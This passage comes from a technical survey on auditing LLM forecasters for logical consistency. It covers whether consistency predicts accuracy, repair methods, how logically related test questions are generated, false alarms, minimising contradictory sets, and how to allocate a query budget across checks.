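With 14 forecasters, the 95% confidence interval on the website questions runs from about 0.76 to 0.98 for Cond's correlation of 0.92, and from about −0.4 to 0.7 for AndOr's 0.20. Cond is therefore very probably the better predictor on those questions. Negation's −0.36 on the news questions has an interval from about −0.8 to 0.3, so it is compatible with no relationship. These intervals assume that the forecasters are independent, but several are the same model with a different prompt, so the real uncertainty is larger. The 0.92 is also probably too high, because it is the highest of ten noisy estimates. Cond's 0.71 on the news questions is probably a more realistic estimate.

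Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be more consistent and better at forecasting. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The correlation was 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

If Cond were linked to accuracy only through what MMLU measures, its correlation with the Brier score would equal its correlation with MMLU multiplied by MMLU's correlation with the Brier score. Since no correlation exceeds one, that product could be at most 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions, but the observed correlations are 0.92 and 0.71. MMLU is an imperfect measure of general ability, though, so a broader kind of ability could still explain the link. With the arbitrage metric, only three of the ten checks (And, Cond and CondCond) predicted accuracy better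 than MMLU on both sets of questions.

Differences in training cutoff could also distort any of these correlations, because a strong model whose training data ended early may forecast worse than a weaker model with more recent data.

The cause of the correlation matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to improve forecasts by removing their contradictions, but little to someone who only wants to rank forecasters before the outcomes are known.

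### Newer models and individual answers

Later studies with newer models also find that more coherent models tend to be more accurate. In their stock-return study, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and Brier score across 15 models. Potash's average gaps and errors for seven models have a rank correlation of about 0.85.

An auditor of a single model needs to know which of its answers to distrust, and a correlation across models can't show that. Potash's experiment also addresses this. In one type of item, the model is given news reports about whether a factory will close, along with each source's track record. It estimates the probability of closure directly. In separate calls, it estimates the probability that a particular source is careful, the probability of closure if that source is careful, and the probability of closure if it is careless. The law of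 total probability combines these three answers into a second estimate of closure. Potash designed the items so that the correct probability is known.

In every model, a larger gap between the two estimates went with a larger error in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap exceeded 0.5 in log-odds, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1.

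Potash notes that part of this link is arithmetic. If two estimates of the same quantity are 0.6 apart, at least one must be wrong by 0.3 or more, but the gap doesn't show which. When the gap was large, the combined estimate was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Small gaps don't guarantee accuracy either, as the average error in those cases was still 0.21 to 0.41.

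Replacing a model's direct answer with one calculated in two steps can greatly reduce accuracy. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) compared Jev with Laya, another model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of labels. Each model sorted 1,000 user requests into 150 specific types, first directly and then through ten broad categories. Multiplying the probability of a category by the probability of a type within it should give the direct probability of that type, as in the Cond check. Both models often broke this rule. Using the two-step probabilities lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points but raised Laya's by 21.3.

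Other results show that coherence does not always predict accuracy. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 small decision models on 50 relations. Fourteen were built on text-generating language models, and their accuracy varied only from 82.4% to 89.2%, while their coherence scores ranged from 64.2 to 83.9 out of 100. A dummy model that ignored the input and spread its probability evenly scored 89.4 for coherence, higher than any real model, but was only 39.8% accurate.

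Matta and colleagues found that common ways of improving a model's calibration left its contradictions unchanged. Raj and colleagues (2023), cited by Paleka and colleagues, found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark.

A check that nearly every model passes can't predict much about a model's other errors. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the forecasters it covers did very well on two simple checks, one on ordered thresholds (such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 or above $220,000) and one on mutually exclusive outcomes.

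### Does fixing one relation fix the others?

If models had a general tendency towards consistency, improving them on one relation should help on others. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on negation, paraphrase, Bayes' rule and monotonicity, using 380 forecasting questions and their variants. For monotonicity, they asked about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2025, 2028 and later years. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on negation but only slightly better on Bayes' rule.

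The researchers then told the models to begin each answer by writing out the opposite question, and to answer both questions together. In a second prompt, they told the models to put the question into a standard wording first. The table gives the percentage of strong violations.

| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6 | 30.8 | 68.6 |
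| GPT-3.5-turbo, opposite question | 37.1 | 41.3 | 51.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, standard wording | 44.0 | 37.5 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4, original | 10.9 | 12.5 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4, opposite question | 2.9 | 17.3 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4, standard wording | 12.6 | 14.4 | 62.7 |

The opposite-question prompt worked for negation, but GPT-4's violations rose from 13 to 18 out of 104 on paraphrase and from 30 to 35 out of 51 on Bayes' rule. Both increases are small in absolute terms and could be chance. GPT-3.5-turbo improved on Bayes' rule with the same prompt. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the prompt reliably helps with other relations, but it doesn't establish that the prompt harms them. The standard-wording prompt failed even on paraphrase, the relation it was meant to improve.

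Paleka and colleagues tried a more systematic repair called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it generates logically related questions, asks the original forecaster about all of them, and moves the forecasts to the consistent values that a trader would choose when betting against them. It can then repeat the process with the corrected forecasts.

One round with all ten checks would take 49 calls to a language model per question, and four rounds would take 49^4, or about 5.8 million. Paleka and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $2,500 per question, even with the inexpensive GPT-4o mini. They therefore limited the experiment to Negation, Paraphrase, the two together, and ExpEvidence. For ExpEvidence, they added a new related question in each round instead of repeating the whole process.

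The table gives the failure rates on news questions after four rounds, with the average arbitrage profit over all ten checks and the Brier score at the bottom. Lower values are better for every measure.

| Check | No repair | Negation repair | Paraphrase repair | Both | ExpEvidence repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% | 53% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% | 18% |
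| Consequence | 10% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| AndOr | 38% | 66% | 39% | 47% | 35% |
| And | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% | 5% |
| Or | 13% | 4% | 9% | 2% | 9% |
| But | 75% | 91% | 79% | 97% | 68% |
| Cond | 88% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| CondCond | 85% | 93% | 84% | 94% | 74% |
| ExpEvidence | 27% | 25% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| Average profit | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

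Each repair improved results on the checks it used. The Negation repair also reduced failures on Paraphrase, Consequence and Or, but it made the forecasts less accurate and more than tripled the failure rate on And. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks.

Repairing a negation error could introduce an And error. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.35 to each of two events, 0.2 to both happening, and 0.2 to the statement that they will not both happen. The forecasts pass the And check because 0.2 is below 0.35. The negation repair gives the two answers of 0.2 equal weight and moves both to 0.5. If the forecasts for the single events stay at 0.35, the conjunction is now rated more likely than either event alone. The original forecast for the conjunction may have been reasonable, in which case the repair made it worse by averaging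 in a bad answer to its negation.

The ExpEvidence repair is an exception to the general conclusion. It lowered the average size of the violations on all ten checks, although Negation failures became more frequent. It also improved the Brier score by about 6%, and the Paraphrase repair improved it by about 5%. Both repairs combine several forecasts, and combining forecasts can improve accuracy by itself. Yuan and colleagues improved the Brier score of their GPT-5.1 forecaster by 6.6% just by averaging ten runs of each question.

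Yuan and colleagues' other results also suggest that consistency contributes little to accuracy. Making the smallest changes that removed every contradiction improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. GPT-5.1 also removed every contradiction when asked to reconcile its own forecasts, but the score got 4% worse. A separate model trained to revise the forecasts improved the score by 9.3%, and by 9.7% when the training included no penalty for inconsistency. When that model wasn't given the reasoning behind the original forecasts, it still removed most of the inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.7%.

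### Three reasons to include a relation

An auditor who wants to find contradictions should favour relations that the model often violates. AndOr would be a good choice for o1-mini on the website questions. It predicts little about accuracy, but each violation proves that at least one answer is wrong.

An auditor who compares forecasters before the outcomes are known should favour relations on which consistency predicts accuracy. Cond, CondCond and And have the best support, but the evidence covers only a few models released in 2024 and forecasts at most a few months ahead. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 tuples from questions about events up to 2028. For now, only consistency can be measured on these, so using them to rank forecasters assumes that the short-term correlations hold over several years. An auditor can at least test the correlations on recent questions that have been settled.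 For a single model, it is more useful to test whether the answers with larger violations also have larger errors.

A relation can also be useful because the model's developers have not used it. If they have repaired a model on Negation and Paraphrase, low failure rates on those checks show that the repair worked there, but the auditor needs other relations to find out whether it worked more widely. The result can depend on which relations are held out. After the combined Negation and Paraphrase repair, GPT-4o mini failed Consequence on 0% of tuples and Or on 2%, but it failed Cond on 98%. An auditor who had held out only Consequence and Or would have wrongly concluded that the improvement was general. A held-out set should therefore include several kinds of relations, especially ones that require the model to combine probabilities.

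## How are logically related questions generated without false alarms?

After choosing the relations, an auditor still has to produce hundreds or thousands of question tuples that satisfy them. If a question labelled as the negation of another isn't quite its negation, a consistent model will seem to contradict itself. Software testers have dealt with the same problem for decades, and most of their tools also work for audits.

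### Properties, generators and shrinking

An ordinary software test compares a program's output with an answer worked out in advance, for example that reversing the list 1, 2, 3 gives 3, 2, 1. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a tool for the programming language Haskell that tests general rules instead. The programmer writes a *property*, a rule that should hold for every input, such as that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. A generator then produces random inputs, 100 by default, and the tool reports any that break the rule. When Claessen and Hughes deliberately wrote this rule without swapping the order, the first random test, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1], broke it. Programmers call this approach property-based testing, and versions now exist for dozens of languages.

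Some properties hold only under a *precondition*. For example, inserting a number in its proper place keeps a list in order only if the list was already in order. QuickCheck discards random lists that are out of order and tries again, but short lists are far more likely to be in order by chance, so the lists it keeps tend to be short. In one run, 81 of the 100 tests inserted a number into a list with at most one element, and a badly wrong program could have passed those 81 tests. Claessen and Hughes recommend using a generator that produces only ordered lists.

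Random counterexamples are often long and full of irrelevant detail, so QuickCheck shrinks them. Hughes (2020) demonstrates this in *How to Specify It!* with the false property that reversing a list leaves it unchanged. Shrinking nearly always ends at [0, 1], whichever list failed first, because a counterexample needs two different numbers and 0 and 1 are the smallest.

Each part has a counterpart in a consistency audit.

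| Property-based testing | Consistency audit |
|---|---|
| Property: reversing a list twice restores it | Check: c(P) + c(not P) = 1 |
| Generator: produces random lists | Generator: writes P and its negation |
| Precondition: the list is in order | Relation: P′ really does imply P |
| Random cases: 100 lists | Random sample of tuples |
| Shrinking: a shorter list that still fails | Fewer questions that still contradict each other |

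Hughes also explains why related inputs should come from a common source. To test whether a program treats equivalent data alike, Hughes builds two data sets from the same list, in two different orders, because two data sets generated at random would almost never be equivalent. Negations and paraphrases should likewise be written from the original question, because an auditor who searched a question bank for ready-made pairs would discard nearly everything.

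### Known relations in place of known answers

Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, is the branch of software testing closest to a consistency audit. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review 93 studies in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* and divide the method into four steps. The tester picks an input, transforms it in a known way, runs the program on both versions, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. For example, if a program labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative, changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the label. The tester never needs to know the right output for either input. A consistency check is a metamorphic relation in which the link between the inputs is logical.

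Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated their relations explicitly, and collected 191 different relations. Most of these require the output to stay the same after a harmless change, and many others require it to differ after a meaningful one. Their tool, LLMORPH, implements 36 of the relations. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all now old models, and 18% of the tests reported a violation.

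In *LLMORPH*, their description of the tool, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) gave GPT-4o the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and asked which geological features glaciers form, using only that information. GPT-4o answered "unknown". After LLMORPH inserted some random spaces, it answered "cirque". Cho and colleagues regard "unknown" as correct, though a reader might disagree because glaciers do carve cirques. A tester doesn't need to decide which answer is right. Extra spaces can't change the right answer, so at least one of the two answers is wrong.

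Cho and colleagues read 967 reported violations and judged 62% to be real faults and 38% to be false alarms. They took about three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that rarely failed counted as much as one that failed often, and the share of false alarms among all the violations may be quite different. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. Earlier studies of other language software had reported rates from 0% to 57%.

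### How one generator writes its questions

The generator that Paleka and colleagues built for their forecasting checks starts with base questions, each with a title, a body that defines exactly what counts as a "yes", and a resolution date by which the outcome should be known. GPT-4o rejected any question whose body didn't match its title or whose conditions were unclear. Of more than 500 website questions, 242 remained for the accuracy tests, even though people had written them for others to bet on.

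The next step is choosing which questions to combine. For each combination, GPT-4o suggests reasons someone might care about it, then scores its relevance from 0 to 10. The instructions give Donald Trump winning the 2024 election and strong economic growth in 2025 as an example of a sensible pair, since one might affect the other. They give a Trump win and a new deadlift record as an example of a bad pair. The scores are used to cut 2,000 combinations to 200 for each check that combines questions.

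The earlier example of SpaceX's valuation given Sri Lanka's rice harvest is a poor test because the harvest has almost no bearing on SpaceX. In the full question, the valuation is for 2030 and the harvest for 2040, so nobody will know whether the condition came true until ten years after the valuation is settled. A contradiction here would be real but matter little to anyone who uses the forecasts. However, the filter also removes a useful test, because a model should ignore irrelevant conditions, and the stock-return experiments of Andrews and Sarkar suggest that models often don't. An auditor who wants to test this can draw a separate sample from the rejected combinations.

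GPT-4o then writes the compound questions. Its prompt recommends asking whether either of two lettered events will occur, because "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to say which. The compound question must also include every condition from the bodies of both original questions, because the forecaster won't see the originals. Ordinary code sets the resolution date, usually to the later of the two original dates.

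Finally, another call to GPT-4o checks that each tuple has the intended structure. For Consequence, the instructions include worked examples. The model should reject a pair that asks whether at least half of the world's people will live in Asia in 2050 and whether Asia will have at least 3 billion residents then, because the first implies the second only if the world's population is at least 6 billion. It should accept a pair in which the threshold for an epidemic drops from 15 infections per 100,000 people to 10, and reject one in which the second definition is merely vaguer.

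This last step can also fail. The instructions include, as an example of a valid inference, that a computer able to receive emails must be connected to the internet. An office can run email on a closed network, so the inference needs an extra assumption, and the same instructions require the model to reject such inferences. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, checked them and was one of the forecasters tested. If it misunderstood a phrase, it could have made the same mistake at every stage. LLMORPH had a similar weakness, because Hermes 2 rewrote many of the inputs and was also tested.

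A stricter filter may remove the awkward cases that models get wrong, so it isn't a complete solution. Hughes tested properties on eight deliberately faulty versions of a program. One property exposed three of the faults. When a precondition excluded the case of inserting the same key twice, the property exposed only one. Similarly, an auditor who throws out every negation that looks confusing may end up testing only the easy ones.

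### Templates, knowledge graphs and model-written questions

A language model can write the questions, but so can templates and programs that use a knowledge graph. A template inserts the original wording into a fixed frame, such as "It is false that …". A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, for example that a poodle is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. A program can follow these links to produce implications.

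| Method | Control over the logic | Naturalness | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | High, since the original wording doesn't change | Low, especially for long compounds | Clumsy or ambiguous grammar |
| Knowledge graph | High for definitions, lower for facts with exceptions | Moderate | A link that is outdated or only usually true |
| Language model | Lowest, so every tuple needs checking | High | A lost condition or a changed date |

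Paleka and colleagues considered something close to a template, which would list the original questions with their conditions and then state the logical operation that joined them. They decided against it partly because a model might treat such an unnatural format differently from ordinary questions. They acknowledge that merging two sets of detailed conditions into one is difficult, and that only the newest models of the time could do it.

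Knowledge graphs avoid that difficulty but cover only stored facts, so they are of little use for forecasts. Their links can also cause false alarms. BeliefBank's rule that a dog has a tail holds for dogs in general, but a model's answer that a particular dog has no tail may be correct because a vet removed it. LogiConBench avoids this problem because the links in its graph hold by definition, so only the translation into English can introduce mistakes.

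Templates seem safest for a model that rarely fails, because a handful of bad tuples could outnumber the real violations. Natural wording is worth a few more bad tuples if the model fails often. An auditor can also run a sample of tuples in both forms. If the failure rate differs sharply between them, either the model is sensitive to the format or the model-written questions are faulty, and reading a few dozen of those questions should show which.

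### Where false alarms come from

Sometimes the rule itself is wrong. Claessen and Hughes used QuickCheck to test a well-understood algorithm and found no errors in the program, but several in the properties they had written for it. The catalogue of 191 relations probably contains a similar error in an entry from research on whether texts agree with each other. Under that rule, if one statement implies a second and a third, then the second implies the third. This is logically invalid, since being a poodle implies both being a dog and having curly hair, but many dogs have straight hair.

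More often, the rule is right but the questions don't fit it. This was the most common cause of false alarms for Cho and colleagues. When their tool tried to misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?", it turned "capital" into "apitpul", which is barely recognizable. Errors in paraphrases can be harder to notice. Cho and colleagues treat "tallest building" and "highest building" as equivalent, though the highest building could also be a small one on a mountain. They point out that replacing "great" with "superb" in a review may legitimately raise its numerical rating, even if a label like "positive" would stay the same. In forecasting, "Will the minister leave office by June?" and "Will the minister resign by June?" look like paraphrases, but only the first covers a dismissal.

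Negating a sentence that contains a word like "all" can make it ambiguous. "All five bills will not pass" can mean that none will pass or that at least one will fail. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 that all five bills will pass, then reads the negated sentence as "none will pass" and gives it 0.1. An auditor who meant "at least one will fail" would expect the two probabilities to add up to 1 and would see 0.4 instead, although both answers may be sensible. The auditor can avoid this ambiguity by writing "It is false that all five bills will pass", which has only one reading.

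"If" is more ambiguous. In elementary logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Logicians call this material implication, and it isn't what most people mean by "if" in a forecast. Suppose a model gives a port strike a probability of 0.1, and a price rise a probability of 0.2 if there is a strike. The material implication then has a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.92. Asked for the probability that "if there is a strike, prices will rise", the model will probably answer 0.2, and an auditor expecting 0.92 would wrongly report a large violation.

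Rules that are safe for statements that are certain can also fail for statements that are only likely. Suppose a forecaster says that if it rains tomorrow, there is a 90% chance that it won't rain heavily. The contrapositive would be that if it rains heavily, it probably won't rain at all, so a contrapositive check on conditional credences would flag good answers. The remedy is to write "given that" for a conditional probability, test it only with relations that hold for conditional probabilities, such as Cond, and avoid putting one condition inside another. Paleka and colleagues note that "P given (Q given R)" has no basis in probability theory.

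Dates are easy to overlook because they are in the small print. Paleka and colleagues took a question from Metaculus whose title is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but whose body accepts a landing up to 31 December 2030. A negation written from the title alone would have a deadline a year earlier. A model that gives 0.08 to a landing by the end of 2030 and 0.03 to one before 2030 would then answer 0.08 to the question and 0.97 to its supposed negation. These add up to 1.05 and give an arbitrage profit of 0.013, which counts as a violation at their tolerance. In another of their questions, about a Russian Moon mission, the title and body agree on a deadline, but the recorded resolution date is a year later. The forecaster is never given that date, but the code uses such dates when it combines questions.

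The last source of false alarms is comparing the answers. LLMORPH uses a small language model to score the similarity of two free-text answers and so judge whether they mean the same thing. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because this method failed to match "unknown" with other wordings of the same answer. In a task about how two people or things are related, 24% arose because several answers were right, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles II's relation to Charles I. This problem disappeared when the model had to choose one of three fixed labels. Credences are similarly easy to compare, as long as the auditor's code reads them correctly, for example by treating "1 in 20" as 0.05 rather than 1.

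### What a small error rate does to an audit

Suppose a model contradicts itself on 1% of tuples, and the generator gets 3% of its tuples wrong. Out of 10,000 tuples, 300 are faulty and 9,700 are sound, and the model contradicts itself on 97 of the sound ones. If all the faulty tuples look like violations, the audit reports 397 violations, of which only 24% are genuine. The apparent failure rate is 3.97%, about four times the true rate. If only half of the faulty tuples look like violations, the genuine share is still only 39%. For nine in ten reported violations to be genuine, no more than about one tuple in 900 could produce a false alarm.

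The same 3% hardly matters when the failure rate is high. GPT-4o mini violated the Cond check on 88% of tuples, and no plausible number of badly written questions could explain that. By contrast, GPT-5.4's failure rate on passive-voice rewordings in CRTBench was 1.3%, or four families out of 300, so four badly written questions could account for all of it.

Faulty tuples can count against the better model even when two models are tested on the same ones. A model that accounts for the extra year in the Mars question will answer 0.08 and 0.97 and fail, while one that ignores the dates will answer 0.08 and 0.92 and pass.

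The most reliable remedy is for a person to read the reported violations, and 397 is a manageable number. Rerunning the failed tests is a poor substitute. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Among those they had checked by hand, 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty inputs failed in all ten runs, as did 21% of the genuine faults. This is unsurprising, since the faulty input is the same in every run. An auditor who kept only the most persistent failures would therefore discard a larger share of the real contradictions than of the faulty questions. Rerunning did help expose false alarms caused by misread answers, at most 11% of which failed every time.

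### Shrinking a contradictory set

Once a violation has survived a check of its wording, the auditor will want to know which answers are in conflict. Suppose a model has answered "yes", in separate sessions, to each of these eight statements about a city's building plans:

1. The bridge will open before the tunnel.
2. The tunnel will open before the station.
3. The station will open before the airport.
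4. The airport will open before the bridge.
5. The bridge will open before the other three.
6. The tunnel will have two lanes.
7. The station will have a car park.
8. The airport will have one runway.

When a set of statements can't all be true, the auditor finds out why by removing one statement at a time, starting from the bottom of the list, and putting it back if the rest no longer contradict each other.

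| Statement removed | Statements left | Still contradictory? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1–7 | Yes | Leave out |
| 7 | 1–6 | Yes | Leave out |
| 6 | 1–5 | Yes | Leave out |
| 5 | 1–4 | Yes | Leave out |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | No | Put back |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | No | Put back |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | No | Put back |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | No | Put back |

The remaining four form a loop in which each project opens before the next and the last opens before the first. All four are needed to produce the contradiction, since any three could be true together. Zeller, who developed a method for reducing failing software tests, calls such a result 1-minimal, meaning removing any single part makes the failure disappear.

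A minimal set isn't always the smallest one. If the auditor had started from the top, they would have removed statements 1, 2 and 3 and kept only statements 4 and 5, which contradict each other on their own. Krook, Smallbone and colleagues (2023), in *QuickerCheck*, explain that QuickCheck has the same limitation, because it keeps the first simplification that works and never goes back to try another. Running the removal in several different orders takes little extra work and may find a smaller set.

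With hundreds of answers, removing large blocks first and single statements later is faster. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, used this strategy on a crash in the Mozilla web browser. Their program reduced the 95 user actions that preceded the crash to three. In another case, it cut 896 lines of a web page to the single line responsible.

The procedure needs only a small change to handle credences. The auditor permanently removes a question if the score of the remaining answers still exceeds the tolerance. The linear program described earlier suits this because removing a question never raises its score.

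### When the answers vary

The model gave the eight answers in separate sessions, so the auditor can remove statements from the saved set without querying the model again. If all the statements had been in one prompt, removing one might have changed the answers to the others, and the auditor would have had to repeat the query after each removal.

Random variation in the model's answers can then mislead the auditor. Suppose only statements 1 to 4 and 6 are left, and the model answers "yes" to each of the first four 80% of the time, independently. After removing statement 6, the auditor would see the contradiction again in only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of attempts. In the rest, it would disappear by chance, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the number of lanes in the tunnel was part of the problem. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises the 41% to 79%, and asking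 15 times raises it to 98%.

Saving the answers takes fewer queries wherever the format allows it. The auditor can then repeat only the few questions that remain at the end, to find out whether each contradiction is frequent or rare. Both kinds of contradiction occur. In the reruns by Cho and colleagues, 62% of the tests that had failed once failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten.

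Shortening the questions themselves also requires new answers and a new check that the relation still holds. Hughes's first attempt at shrinking made valid data invalid by changing a 1 to a 0. Deleting "by the end of 2030" from a question but not from its negation would likewise make a tuple invalid.

### Do most faults have small counterexamples?

QuickCheck starts with very small inputs and increases their size as tests pass. Krook and colleagues say from experience that a small input is often enough to break a property, but they don't test this. The two Mozilla successes are consistent with it, but they are too few to show how common small counterexamples are.

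There is a better argument for yes/no answers. The loop of four statements above contains no contradictory pair or triple, so an auditor who checked only groups of three would miss it. But if the auditor also asks whether the bridge will open before the station, "yes" contradicts statements 3 and 4 together, and "no" contradicts statements 1 and 2 together. Either answer therefore creates a contradiction among three answers. Adding questions in this way shortens a loop of any length, and it also works for longer arguments if the auditor asks about the intermediate conclusions. A large contradiction therefore implies a small one, though possibly among questions that nobody has asked yet.

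The argument is weaker for credences, because small errors can add up over many steps, as in the earlier example of a bridge with 20 monthly deadlines. That example also had a small counterexample, but finding it required comparing the right two answers. Small tuples are therefore a sensible place to start, as long as some of them connect questions many steps apart, because they take less compute to run, are easier to verify and are less likely to contain a wording mistake.

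## How should a fixed query budget be divided?

An auditor can fit more checks into a fixed budget by saving each answer and reusing it. For a single pair of propositions, P and Q, Negation needs two answers, And, Or and But need three each, and AndOr needs four, so running the checks separately takes 15 queries. But the five checks involve only six different questions: P, Q, "not P", "P and Q", "P or Q", and "Q and not P". Asking each question once and reusing the answers takes 6 queries instead of 15.

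### When shared answers fail together

The drawback of sharing answers between checks is that one bad answer can cause several violations. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to P, 0.5 to "not P", 0.4 to Q, 0.2 to "P and Q", 0.7 to "P or Q", and 0.2 to "Q and not P". These answers pass all five checks. If the model had given 0.8 to P instead, it would have failed Negation, Or, AndOr and But. An auditor who counts these four violations as independent evidence will be too confident in the result.

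Statisticians call results that tend to go wrong together a *cluster*. Clusters also form within a single relation when the same question appears in many tuples. Suppose an auditor combines 20 questions into all 190 possible pairs and runs the And check on each. If each question has a 10% chance of getting an answer so far off that every pair containing it fails, the expected failure rate is 19%. With 190 independent pairs, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) would be 2.8 percentage points. Because each question appears in 19 pairs, it is 12 points, about the same as for ten pairs with no questions in common. The other 180 pairs may help to show which questions are at fault, but they add almost no precision to the estimate.

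To estimate a rate, the auditor should therefore divide the questions into separate groups and combine questions only within a group. The auditor can then calculate the standard error from how much the failure rate varies between groups, even if results within a group depend on one another.

Sharing answers between different relations does less harm, because each relation still gets only one result per pair. With 6,000 queries, an auditor could run all five checks on 1,000 pairs, but only 400 tuples per check if every check had its own questions. The larger sample makes the estimate of each relation's failure rate more precise, and using the same pairs makes comparisons between relations fairer. The auditor has to account for clustering only when combining results from several relations.

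### Dividing queries to estimate a failure rate

An auditor who wants one overall failure rate for several relations can use *stratified sampling*, which means drawing a separate random sample from each relation and combining the results using fixed weights. The weights reflect a judgement about how much each relation matters, for instance because users often ask questions that involve it or because it predicts forecasting errors.

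*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) gives the variance of the combined estimate for model evaluations. If relation j has weight w, a standard deviation of σ between tuples, and a sample of n tuples, it contributes

w²σ² / n

to the variance. One more tuple reduces this by about w²σ²/n² and costs c queries. The budget is best divided when the last query spent on each relation brings the same reduction, since otherwise the auditor could gain by moving queries from one relation to another. That happens when n is proportional to

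wσ / √c.

This is the cost-weighted form of *Neyman allocation*. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the basic rule in 1934. For a relation with failure rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is 50%. The rule therefore assigns more tests to relations that are important, need few queries per test and have results that are hard to predict.

The table applies it to three equally weighted relations and a budget of 10,000 queries, with new questions for every tuple. The pilot failure rates are hypothetical.

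| Relation | Pilot failure rate | σ | Queries per tuple | Tuples | Queries | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 20% | 0.400 | 2 | 2,409 | 4,819 | 482 |
| AndOr | 5% | 0.218 | 4 | 928 | 3,713 | 46 |
| And | 1% | 0.099 | 3 | 489 | 1,468 | 5 |

The average of the three failure rates then has a standard error of 0.39 percentage points. Giving each relation the same number of queries would raise it to 0.42, and giving each the same number of tuples would raise it to 0.47. The gain is modest, and an auditor using equal numbers of tuples could get the same precision with 42% more queries.

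Neyman allocation is also a poor choice if the auditor cares about each relation separately. It leaves And with about five expected violations and a standard error of 0.45 percentage points on a violation rate of 1%. An auditor who wants to know whether And fails on 0.5% or 1.5% of tuples should set a minimum sample for it first and use Neyman allocation for the rest of the budget.

In this example, sharing answers works about as well. The three checks need only five different questions per pair, so 10,000 queries cover 2,000 pairs and give 2,000 tuples for each relation. The standard error of the average would be 0.35 points if the checks failed independently, and 0.43 if the rarer violations occurred only on pairs where the more common ones also occurred. The standard error for the And check alone would fall by half, to 0.22. Sharing is therefore the better starting point when several relations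 can use the same questions, and Neyman allocation is more useful when they can't.

The rule also requires failure rates that the auditor doesn't know in advance, and a small pilot can give misleading estimates. If And really fails on 1% of tuples, a pilot of 50 tuples has a 60% chance of containing no violations. The estimated σ would then be zero, so And would get no more queries. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that errors from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split. To guard against this, the auditor can add one imaginary violation and one imaginary pass to each relation's pilot results. No violations in 50 tuples then becomes one in 52, so And gets about 640 tuples in the main sample instead of none.

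*TS-Neyman* (2026) introduces a method that updates its variance estimates during the audit. Before each step, it draws a random value for every group's variance from the range that the data so far make plausible. It then samples from the group where another observation would help most if those values were true. A group with few observations has a wide range of plausible values, so the value drawn for it is sometimes high, which gives the group another chance to be sampled.

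An auditor who has no pilot data can make each group's sample size proportional to its weight. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that this minimises an upper bound on the error that holds for any failure rates. Neyman allocation minimises the variance instead, but it requires knowing how much each group varies.

### How many wordings does an estimate need?

A failure rate also depends on how the auditor words the questions, and adding more tuples with the same wording doesn't remove that source of error. Suppose Negation fails on 20% of tuples on average, but the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the auditor tests 1,000 tuples in a single wording, the estimate of the average over all wordings has a standard error of about 5.2 points, nearly all of it from the choice of wording. Testing 100 tuples in each of ten wordings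 takes the same number of queries and reduces the standard error to about 2.0 points. To estimate a failure rate, it is therefore better to spread many wordings across different tuples than to repeat every tuple in every wording.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in a model's estimated score on the MMLU multiple-choice exam, while prompt wording accounted for only 2.7%. The best use of the budget was to add questions until they ran out, then add wordings. Asking each question three times in the same wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from this plan. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) also reports more error from test items than from prompts in one experiment with a Qwen model, with standard errors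 of 0.0084 and 0.0027 respectively.

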